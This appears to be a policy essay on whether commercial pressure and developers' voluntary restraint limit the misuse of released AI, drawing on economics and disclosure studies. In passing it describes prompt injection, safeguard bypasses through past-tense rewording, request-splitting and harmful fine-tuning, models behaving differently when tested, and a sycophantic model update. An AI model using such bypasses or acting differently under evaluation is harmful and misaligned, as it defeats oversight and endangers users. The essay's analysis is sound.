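# Market feedback and voluntary restraint as limits on the misuse of released AI

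## Misuse after release, market feedback and voluntary restraint

Companies release general-purpose AI systems (software that can write text and code, produce images and speech, and operate a computer) to very large numbers of people, some of whom use them to do harm. Criminal law applies to the users, and in some places regulation applies to the companies. Two other limits may restrain the companies without legal compulsion. The first is commercial pressure from customers, business partners, app stores, payment firms, insurers and investors, who can make a harmful product costly for its developer until the developer fixes it. The second is the developer's own decision to hold back or withdraw a dangerous capability.

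Much depends on market feedback and voluntary restraint because AI law moves slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, that the best systems improve from month to month while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Most risk management by developers remains voluntary. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

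### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to harm others and the system does what the person asks. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI changes what that user can accomplish. The size of that change depends on the user's expertise, the task, the model's reliability, the available tools and any restrictions on use, so the same release can help a novice a great deal but hardly help a professional criminal. In a malfunction, the system fails to do what its developer or user intended, and the person relying on it usually bears the harm.

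Voice cloning for fraud is a clear case of misuse. A scammer copies the voice of an executive or a family member and asks the victim for money. Bengio and colleagues count executives who authorised transfers of millions among the documented victims. The cloning tool worked as its maker intended. The image editor in xAI's chatbot Grok also worked as intended, at least in the sense that it followed instructions, when users had it undress photographs of real people. A chatbot that cited a reduced fare for bereaved airline passengers when no such fare existed is a clear case of malfunction, since nobody wanted that answer and nobody was trying to hurt anyone.

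Prompt injection is hard to classify as either misuse or malfunction. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) reads them and acts against the interests of the person it is working for. As in misuse, someone intends harm, but the system is no longer working for its user. Bengio and colleagues discuss it alongside malfunctions, as a failure that an attacker causes on purpose. It seems better to group it with malfunctions here too, because the person harmed is typically the one who chose the product and can complain or stop using it. If the hijacked agent goes on to attack strangers, the case looks much more like misuse.

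Commercial pressure on a firm depends on who its product harms. Most misuse causes third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither buy from the firm nor invest in it. A woman who sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice has probably never heard of the company that made the cloning tool, and she has no subscription to cancel. The company's customer is the scammer, and the tool worked as he intended.

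### What a developer can still change after release

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can therefore monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer has none of these powers over the downloaded copies.

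Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set two OpenAI releases side by side. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was drawing more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote, and OpenAI has no comparable way to take that one back. (The GPT-4o fault was a malfunction, but a provider would pull the same lever against misuse.)

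People who download a model can also alter it. Many developers use separate programs to block harmful requests or answers, but someone running the model at home can leave these filters out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests puts the safeguard in its weights, where it is harder to remove, but a modest amount of further training on harmful examples can undo it. Casper and colleagues think defences against such tampering can at best make it burdensome.

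After an open release, websites that distribute models can still delist a harmful version. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer version and hope that people switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. They acknowledge, however, that one professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download.

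Hosting has its own weaknesses. Users still get forbidden answers out of hosted models by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts, and some providers let customers train a hosted model further, which can override its safeguards. If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the model becomes close to an open one, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. Still, the difference between hosting and open release is large. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, because a developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterward.

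### Market feedback

Market feedback is commercial pressure on a developer from its customers, partners, platforms, payment companies, insurers and investors. A customer can switch to a competitor, an insurer can refuse cover or raise the premium, and an investor can sell. Some of the strongest pressure may come from intermediaries that developers need in order to reach users or collect money, such as app stores, card networks and sites that host models. Economists who study corporate wrongdoing use the term "reputational penalty" for the damage to a firm when customers, investors or other commercial parties start dealing with it on worse terms, not counting any fine or compensation it pays.

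The idea is close to what Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, call market governance mechanisms, but their term is broader. It includes insurance, auditing, buyers' purchasing standards and investors' checks before they commit money, and much of this shapes a firm's conduct before anything goes wrong. They argue that such mechanisms should be used alongside regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. One reason for caution is that their formula values an AI investment as the investor's expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it.

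Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of the decision to release an AI system, gives a compact way to see what market feedback would have to do. A private laboratory choosing a release policy *r* maximises

U(r) = π(r) − χ · J(r)

where π is its profit under that policy, J is the total harm that follows (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory treats as its own cost. At χ = 0 the laboratory ignores the harm entirely, and at χ = 1 it weighs every bit of it. Market feedback raises χ by making other people's losses expensive to the developer. A developer with a conscience also has a higher χ, with no outside pressure at all, which is part of why the two are so hard to tell apart from outside.

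### Voluntary restraint

Voluntary restraint is a developer's choice, not required by law, to withhold, delay, limit or withdraw a capability. It comes in roughly six forms.

- Withholding: the developer builds or discovers a capability and does not release it.
- Access for selected users: the developer gives the capability only to people it has vetted, sometimes as a defender-first window, a period in which chosen defenders use it to protect themselves before wider release, as Anthropic tried with Claude Mythos.
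- Removing dangerous material from training data: the developer filters out, for instance, texts on making pathogens, so that the model never learns the subject well.
- Usage rules: the developer forbids certain uses in its terms and closes the accounts of people it catches breaking them.
- Filters: the developer runs programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
- Withdrawal: the developer switches off a capability, or a whole model, that it has already released.

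These forms of restraint differ in how well they work once weights are public. Users can remove filters, and withdrawing the model no longer prevents its use. Usage rules still formally apply, but Tse and colleagues point out that modified versions that people upload often omit them. Gated access works only until the weights are published. Before publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners examine it in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely.

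Removing dangerous material from the training data is the safeguard that holds up best after release, because a downloader cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it resists harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences that developers add later in development. However, one attempt proved ineffective in gpt-oss, users can paste the missing information into the conversation, and no one yet knows how well the method works for capabilities such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

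### Orders, requests and threats from governments

A developer that withdraws a model because of a government order is not responding to market feedback or exercising voluntary restraint. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30. An observer who saw only that a leading developer had withdrawn its best models over security fears might well have mistaken this for voluntary restraint.

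Government requests are harder to classify as voluntary or compulsory. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. A company that complies with a request it could refuse is acting voluntarily in some sense, but it may not feel very free to refuse if it has just watched a competitor receive an order. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and to report malicious activity to the government, and the commerce secretary listed those commitments in the letter withdrawing the export controls.

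Industries regulate themselves partly because they expect legislation if they don't, an effect political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. The threat of regulation can also lead an app store or a bank to drop a developer to keep its own regulator away. So when a firm gives way to its customers while an investigation is pending, it is hard to tell what the customers could have achieved alone. The clearest evidence for either market feedback or voluntary restraint comes from the few cases where no government was involved.

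### The two arguments

The case that commercial pressure limits misuse is really a chain of claims, and every one of them has to hold. Market feedback contains the misuse of a released capability only if:

1. somebody notices the harm;
2. a party with leverage over the developer learns of it;
3. that party loses by the harm, or cares enough to act anyway;
4. the developer can undo the release;
5. the developer does so before most of the harm is done.

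A chain of five conditions like this is weaker than it looks. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. The conditions are not independent, since a front-page scandal satisfies the first two together, but they can also fail together. Victims of AI-enabled fraud and faked sexual images often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, and payment companies don't hear about incidents that no one reports. Even a victim who reports the incident may not know which tool the offender used.

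Whether a developer can undo a release depends mostly on whether the model is hosted. Timing is a separate problem, because even a willing developer may act too late. The exposure window is the time between the release of a harmful capability and when its misuse is effectively stopped. For a hosted model, the window may close within hours of a decision to turn the feature off, but that decision can take weeks, and turning the feature off does not recover stolen money or images already in circulation. For an open-weight model, the window may never close.

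Restraint can act before anyone is hurt, so it does not have to wait for a victim to complain. It has its own conditions. Restraint limits misuse only if:

1. the developer foresees the misuse;
2. the measure binds the people who would misuse the capability;
3. no substitute is at hand, meaning another tool that gives a would-be misuser much the same capability;
4. the developer keeps to the measure when rivals do not.

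Misuse is hard to foresee because tests before release miss things. Researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, and newer models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. A measure can also stop many people and still miss those who would do the most damage. Commey's model, for example, assumes that sophisticated misusers can remove default safeguards, though such safeguards may deter opportunistic ones.

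Advocates of restraint overlook the condition about substitutes most often, partly because it has nothing to do with the developer's sincerity. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. A well-funded group may steal weights, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign release, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software can do none of these. In that case, restraint delays the volunteers more than the attackers.

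Competition can weaken voluntary restraint in two ways. A cautious developer risks losing customers to a less careful firm while it runs more tests, and its rivals' products are the most likely substitutes for any model it restricts. Restraint by a developer far ahead of its rivals can limit misuse for as long as the lead lasts, whatever the others do, but a developer level with its rivals may keep all its promises and have little effect on misuse.

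## Why markets punish harm to customers more than harm to outsiders

Harm puts commercial pressure on a developer only if someone who deals with the developer loses from it or cares enough to act anyway. Economists studied this long before chatbots were sold, mostly to explain why sellers who could cheat their customers usually don't. Their explanation depends on the injured person being someone who might buy again, so it applies poorly if most victims of misuse have never bought anything from the developer.

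### How the threat of lost business keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced any contract. They assumed that managers care only about money, not honesty for its own sake, and that buyers cannot judge a product's quality until they have paid for it. The seller promises high quality and can then deliver it or charge the same price for something that costs less to make.

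Cheating brings in extra profit once. The buyers then find out, tell each other and stop buying, and the seller loses the profit on every later sale. Suppose an honest seller earns a surplus of H each period, over and above its costs and what it could earn elsewhere, while a cheat earns C in one period and nothing afterwards. At an interest rate of r per period, the honest stream is worth H/r today and the cheat's single payoff is worth C/(1 + r). Honesty therefore pays as long as

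C / H < (1 + r) / r

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is worthwhile only if it earns more than 21 times the profit of an ordinary honest period.

Informed buyers are not enough to keep a seller honest. If competition pushes the price down to cost, H is zero, so a seller loses nothing when its customers leave and will cheat even though everyone finds out. The threat of leaving works only if customers pay somewhat more than cost, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". Competing sellers then spend much of the premium on things like advertising and expensive signs, which become worthless if the firm loses its good name. This spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits when it cheats.

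The threat of losing future sales deters cheating only under certain conditions. Buyers must know who made the product. If they can't tell, the lost sales fall on every firm in the industry, and each firm bears only a small part of the damage it does. Buyers must also hear about the cheating and remember it. If they forget, or if new buyers keep arriving who never heard, cheating is more profitable. The firm must also expect to keep selling. When everybody knows which period will be its last, no price premium is high enough to deter cheating, because the firm has no later sales to lose. Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced firm cannot come back under a new name. The maker of a cheap voice-cloning app who plans to close it in six months and open another fails the last two conditions, and reputation would hardly restrain him even from cheating his own subscribers.

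When a seller cheats a customer, the victim can decide not to buy again. If the product is as good as the seller promised but the harm falls on a passer-by, buyers have learned nothing bad about what they will get next time, and the passer-by has no purchases to withhold. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but the company's customers have no direct reason to buy less from it as long as the plating is as good as ever. Economists call a cost like the fishermen's an externality, because it is not borne by the people whose activity causes it.

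Unlike pollution, misuse can directly serve what a customer wants. The electroplater's customers don't want dead fish, and at most they get a slightly lower price because the company saved on waste disposal. A scammer who subscribes to a voice-cloning service wants the capability that hurts the victim, so a developer that removes it disappoints a paying customer.

### A chatbot and an image tool

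Suppose two companies each have 100,000 subscribers, and each subscriber who stays is worth $500 in future profit. One company sells a chatbot that gives its users confident but wrong financial advice. The other sells an image tool that works as advertised, and 1,000 of its subscribers use it to make fake sexual images of 2,000 strangers. Assume the harm is $500 for each misled user and $5,000 for each person in the images, though the second figure is surely too low. The total harm is then $10 million in each case if the chatbot misleads 20,000 users. Each company could repair its product for $3 million.

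Then the newspapers report both stories. The 20,000 people who lost money cancel the chatbot. The image tool loses 1,000 subscribers who are disgusted by what they read, and the rest find it as useful as before.

| | Chatbot that misleads its users | Image tool used against strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $10 million | $10 million |
| Who bears it | 20,000 subscribers | 2,000 people who never subscribed |
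| Subscribers who leave in protest | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost to the company of doing nothing | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of the repair | $3 million | $3.5 million |

The repair costs the image company an extra $0.5 million because the 1,000 subscribers who were making the images leave once the tool refuses to make them. Managers who looked only at profit would repair the chatbot but not the image tool. In Commey's terms, χ (the share of the harm that a developer counts as its own cost) is 1 for the chatbot company and 0.05 for the image company.

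The example assumes that few people leave the image tool, so it isn't evidence that few would. It does show how strong the reaction would have to be to change the company's decision. The company makes the repair once doing nothing costs it more than $3.5 million. If customers are the only source of pressure, more than 7,000 of them must leave, or 7% instead of 1%. If only 1,000 leave, the victims must be able to recover more than 30% of their losses in court. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how strongly people who deal with a firm react when it harms someone else.

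### Fines and share prices in the City of London

Stock-market studies offer the best measure of that reaction outside AI. Researchers take the fall in a company's value when news of misconduct comes out, adjust for the overall market's movement, and subtract the fines and compensation the company has to pay. The remainder is an estimate of the reputational penalty.

In most countries, news of an offence comes out over years, so it is hard to tell which day's share price movement to count. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain. From 2001 to early 2011, its financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange generally published nothing about an investigation until it was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Investors almost never sued afterwards. The study began with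 341 enforcement cases, 83 of which involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. It excluded cases in which news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other news had come out at the same time, which left 40.

Over the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell on average 1.68% further than the market's movement would predict. Fines came to 0.15% of company value and compensation to 0.12%, so about 1.41% was reputational loss. That loss is roughly nine times the fines, the ratio the study is known for, and about five times the fines and compensation together.

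Armour and colleagues then sorted the cases by victim. In 26 of them the company had harmed its customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable mortgage-linked policies, and the shares fell by 2.62%. In the other 14 the company had harmed people who did not trade with it, and the shares rose by 0.24%, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Penalties do not explain the gap, since the fines for harming outsiders were somewhat higher (0.19% of company value against 0.13%). The loss of future profits from the forbidden practice does not seem to explain it either, because among the companies that harmed customers or investors, shares fell no further when the offence had clearly been profitable.

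Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the published test statistic implies a standard error of about one percentage point, so the data are compatible with a true loss of nearly 2% for harming outsiders. The difference between harm to customers or investors and harm to outsiders is better established. It is statistically significant, and the same pattern appears when the excluded cases are included. In the largest set, of 80 cases, however, the loss for harming customers and investors shrinks to 1.32% and passes only one of two significance tests.

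Seven of the 14 companies had failed to report their transactions properly, which is unlikely to cause a public outcry. Four cases are much closer to AI misuse. These were banks that had neglected their checks against money laundering, where the client commits the crime and the bank is at fault for not stopping him. Their fines ran from £750,000 to about £2.3 million. Four cases of this kind are too few to settle much.

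### Pollution

If customers, employees and investors punish firms for hurting strangers, the effect should show up in environmental offences, where the harm is often serious and newspapers report it. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) report in the abstract of *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies that broke environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value, but that the losses were about the size of the legal penalties and varied with them. They concluded that fines, damages and clean-up orders discipline polluters, and reputation mostly doesn't.

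Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's digest of the study, covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and the two-day share-price movements around the first press report of each. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% after reports of an allegation and 1.58% after reports of formal charges. The study also had penalty data for 148 of the violations. In these cases, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average bill for clean-up and compliance was $93.6 million, in 2000 dollars. Together these came to 2.26% of company value, against an average share-price loss of 0.62%.

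Taken literally, those last two numbers mean that polluters lost less than they had to pay, which would leave no room for a reputational penalty. That probably overstates the case, because investors reading a first report could not know the final bill, and a few enormous clean-ups pull up the average. In the 1999 paper, which covered 283 violations, the average clean-up or compliance cost was about $60 million and the median was $8 million. When the economists left out cases that first came to light at settlement, the reputational part was about 20.5% of the share-price loss, but still not statistically different from zero. A modest reputational penalty for harming outsiders is therefore possible, but a large one seems unlikely, at least on average.

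Fraud costs firms far more in lost reputation than pollution does. Mirova reports, from earlier work by members of the same group, that lost reputation made up over 90% of what firms paid for defrauding the parties they traded with. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied companies that had deceived investors by publishing false accounts. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 for expected legal penalties and $2.71 for lost reputation. These ratios may be too high, since Armour and colleagues mention a more recent study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, possibly because it included milder cases. Still, the gap between the reputational losses for deceiving investors and for polluting a river is too wide for that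 to close.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the pollution analysis for the original period and confirmed the result, though Wehrly also co-wrote the original study, so the check was not wholly independent. When the same design was applied to more recent violations, share prices fell by less, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies paying them, so if the law was the main deterrent, it had probably become weaker for firms of a given size.

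### The argument for AI misuse

Applied to AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Customers, investors and partners punish a firm mainly when its conduct gives them reason to expect worse treatment themselves.
2. Most misuse harms people who do not deal with the developer.
3. The law does not make the developer pay for most of that harm.
4. So a developer guided by profit will spend less on preventing misuse than the harm would justify, and will attend sooner to faults that hurt its own users.

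Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call the problem a market failure. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. In their example, a system lets people create sexual images of someone without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, an anonymous participant describes developers as facing "privatized profits but socialized harms". The participant was referring to firms racing towards AI that could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue them, but misuse involves a less extreme form of the same incentive.

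Applying findings about banks and polluters to AI developers is an inference. The share-price evidence behind premise 1 concerns mis-sold policies, false accounts and chemical spills, mostly at listed companies. There are fewer studies of AI incidents, and they belong in the discussion of investors and insurers. The studies of banks and polluters are still a reasonable place to start. They suggest that the gap comes from whether the news tells customers anything about their own next purchase, and that explanation does not depend on the industry.

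### Customers and employees who care about strangers

A natural objection to premise 1 is that people are not that selfish. Karpoff and colleagues give several versions of it in the 1999 paper. Customers may boycott a polluter, and employees may want more pay to work there. A town may refuse to host the next plant of a company with a bad record. Customers may also draw conclusions about the product, because a firm that falsifies its discharge reports may be cutting corners elsewhere. This last version works even if premise 1 is true, because harm to strangers is evidence of how the firm will treat its own buyers. A business customer who reads that criminals easily got past an AI developer's safeguards could reasonably wonder how well the developer guards the customer's data.

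These mechanisms surely exist, but polluters were exposed to all of them, and the pollution studies found little or no effect on average. A share price reflects investors' guesses about boycotts, recruitment and planning permission, so if concern for strangers cost polluters much, their share prices should have shown it.

AI could be different. Mirova points out that the original sample ends before social media and before sustainable investing became common. The newer data in the replication weaken that point but do not refute it. People can also grasp a faked sexual image more easily than a chemical in a storm sewer, and when the image plainly comes from one named product, they can direct their anger at its maker. But people often cannot see who made the tool behind a misuse. The target of a cloned voice does not know which tool produced it, so any disgust spreads over all voice-cloning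 companies, including the careful ones, as in Klein and Leffler's case of goods that buyers cannot trace to a firm.

Averages also hide rare disasters. If one firm in 100 went bankrupt after harming outsiders and the other 99 lost nothing, the average penalty would be about 1%, which a study of this size could easily miss. Cautious managers might still change their behaviour for fear of being that one firm. This seems to be the strongest argument that reputation limits misuse, and the studies cannot refute it. But it implies that firms will guard against scandal, which may not mean guarding against harm. A developer could avoid scandal by preventing conspicuous abuses and paying less attention to the rest.

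*Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, by Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, compares firms' behaviour before and after serious violations such as oil spills and large labour verdicts. Firms did more to improve their reputation after exposure, but these actions usually did not benefit the people the violation had hurt. Firms aimed them at consumers whatever the offence, and the stock market responded well. Similarly, after a scandal about images of non-subscribers, an AI developer might publicise a new privacy feature for subscribers, which would leave the tool as dangerous as before even though the scandal had harmed the firm somewhat.

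### Victims who are also customers

Premise 2 holds for most misuse, but the distinction between customers and outsiders is becoming less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. With that many users, a fair number of the people whom scammers target with AI will have accounts with the company whose model wrote the message. And when an image tool is part of a social network, the people in the photographs may well be members.

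The threat of losing customers gives a company only a weak incentive to prevent misuse, even when the victims are its own customers, because leaving does not protect them. A customer whom a chatbot misleads can protect herself by cancelling, but one defrauded by a scammer who used the chatbot is just as exposed to the scammer after cancelling, and she has lost a useful product. She might cancel anyway out of anger, but she lacks the self-interested reason to leave that Klein and Leffler's buyers have. A social network is a partial exception, because a person who leaves and removes her pictures becomes harder to target there.

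Open-weight models weaken market feedback even when the person harmed is a user. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home pays the developer nothing, so the developer loses no sale if that person switches to another model. The developer's paying customers, if it has any, may be using a different product.

### Liability

Premise 3 is the one governments could most easily make false. The pollution studies are encouraging. Their victims were largely outsiders, yet shareholders lost money because courts and regulators made the company pay. Such liability is not market feedback in the sense used here, since the pressure comes from courts, but it can still make investors and insurers care about people they have no dealings with.

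A standard result in the economics of crime, which the 1999 paper uses, is that the expected total penalty for an offence, legal and reputational together, should equal the harm it does to society. Fines can therefore be modest where the reputational penalty is large, as with fraud, but must make up nearly the whole penalty where it is close to zero. Karpoff and colleagues apply this reasoning to the US Sentencing Commission's proposals, arguing that higher fines for environmental crimes than for other business crimes make sense only if reputational penalties for pollution are small. British fines were also higher for harming outsiders, but only slightly. The total penalty for harming outsiders was about 0.19% of a company's value, compared with 2.62% for harming customers or investors.

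Tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing rules fit. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, especially when most information about a company's risk management is private. Responsibility is also spread over the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that deployed it and the user. Misuse adds to the difficulty, because the criminal who harmed the victim is the obvious person to blame. Some experts expect liability to give basic protection to people harmed by using or interacting with AI systems, but a stranger whose photograph someone else uploaded has neither used nor interacted with one. In the invented example, she and the other victims would need to recover more than 30% of their losses before the image company found the repair worth making.

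## Investors and insurers

The studies of banks and polluters took share prices as a forecast of how customers, employees and regulators would respond to bad news about a firm. Investors also have power over AI developers, who need their money for computers and staff. Insurers have power over any developer that wants cover for losses it might not survive. Both could require better safeguards as a condition of funding or cover, but they have little reason to do so unless misuse threatens their own money.

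### What capital can do to a private company

A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by issuing shares, and it reduces the pay of managers who are paid partly in shares. This pressure applies only to companies whose shares trade publicly, and OpenAI's do not. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to list its shares, but in early November it still had not set a price or a date, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

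Investors can influence a private developer mainly when it raises new money, by offering a lower valuation, asking for a board seat or declining to invest. These threats are more effective when the company is short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing document, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. An investor who objected to criminals' use of its Claude models would therefore have little influence for now by refusing to invest more. But Financial Express reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in spending commitments at the end of September, nearly all for computing. That is almost seven times its cash, so it may well need outside money again. Even then, new investors would have to care about misuse, and xAI closed a large funding round in January 2026 during the scandal over Grok's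 images.

Shareholders of a listed US company can also propose and vote on resolutions, such as one asking for a report on how criminals use the company's models. These resolutions are usually advisory, though a large protest vote can embarrass the board. Founders who keep shares with extra votes can ignore such protests. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company. If Anthropic listed its shares, it would have a share price, but its new shareholders would therefore have little say in how it is run.

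AI developers buy liability insurance whether or not they are publicly traded, and an insurer can charge them more or refuse to cover them.

Private companies are also exempt from most public reporting. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues blame changes in the 2012 JOBS Act that let large private firms stay out of the US reporting system, and they urge lawmakers to reverse those changes. For now, the best evidence on what investors learn about AI harms comes from listed companies.

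### What listed companies tell their investors

US law requires listed companies to describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, they weigh both the probability and the size of the effect, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025).

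This standard is called financial materiality. Under impact materiality, a company must report harm it does to other people, even if the harm never costs the company anything. The EU's sustainability reporting rules use double materiality, which requires both.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. The annual reports of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the kind of risk in the Gemini case both before and after it happened, but contained nothing that matched the Turkish case. The news sites lost readers and revenue, while Alphabet's shareholders had little financial reason to care. Under double materiality, the news sites' losses would have counted in deciding what Alphabet had to report.

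Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on a large scale in *Whose Risks Count?*. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed an annual report before the incident and another regular report after it, so the researchers could check whether it had warned investors about that type of risk.

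In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or half, the company did not warn of that type of risk in its filings either before or after the incident. In 845 it warned both times, in 99 it warned only afterwards, and in the other seven it dropped an existing warning. The filings covered 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on the AI itself) and 2% of harms to society, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power.

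The filings probably warned of at most half of the incidents, because the test for a matching warning is lenient. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about a Bing chatbot that later made things up. When risks were grouped into only seven broad categories, 42% of incidents still had no matching warning, and 26% had none even when a mention of any AI harm counted.

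Companies rarely told investors about particular incidents. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported only 33. In April 2026 hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned investors about attacks on its AI systems, and its next filing changed that warning only in general terms.

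The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, examined over 30,000 annual reports and found that 4% of companies named AI as a risk in their 2020 reports and 43% in their 2024 reports, though many of the passages were generic. Allmendinger and colleagues doubt that experience of harm drove the increase. They counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, when companies were publishing annual reports on 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Companies seem to have started warning about AI because it was being widely discussed.

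### Misuse in the filings

This comparison leaves out most misuse, which makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records name no company that provided or deployed the AI. Many of the others involve companies that do not file with the SEC. OpenAI, a private company, appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

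When misuse is traced to a listed company, the chance that the company had already warned of it in its filings depends on the kind of misuse. There was no matching warning for 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, or for 62 of the 64 incidents of disinformation and surveillance. Deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook are typical of the fraud cases. The people who believe them bear the loss, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Of the fraud incidents without an earlier warning, 25% led to one in the next filing, compared with 9% for incidents of all kinds.

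Warnings about cyberattacks and weapons have spread fastest. At the end of 2022, one company in the sample disclosed that AI could contribute to them, and by the third quarter of 2026, 45% did. This seems to be the clearest sign that investors now hear about misuse, but a company that issues such a warning isn't necessarily accepting responsibility for anyone's AI. A bank, for example, may issue one because it expects hackers to attack it with AI.

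A company may also leave a harm out of its filings because the harm is small relative to the company's size. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, even though some of these involved its own workers. A fraud that would ruin a start-up may be immaterial to Amazon. Investors are therefore a weak check on the largest companies, whose products reach the most people, and start-ups that such a fraud would ruin usually have no listed shares.

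Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed but had no data on what the incidents cost them, so some undisclosed harms may have been expensive. Still, discrimination and privacy violations, for which victims can complain or sue, appeared in the filings far more often than harms to society at large, for which hardly anyone has a claim. One would expect this pattern if companies warn mainly of risks to themselves.

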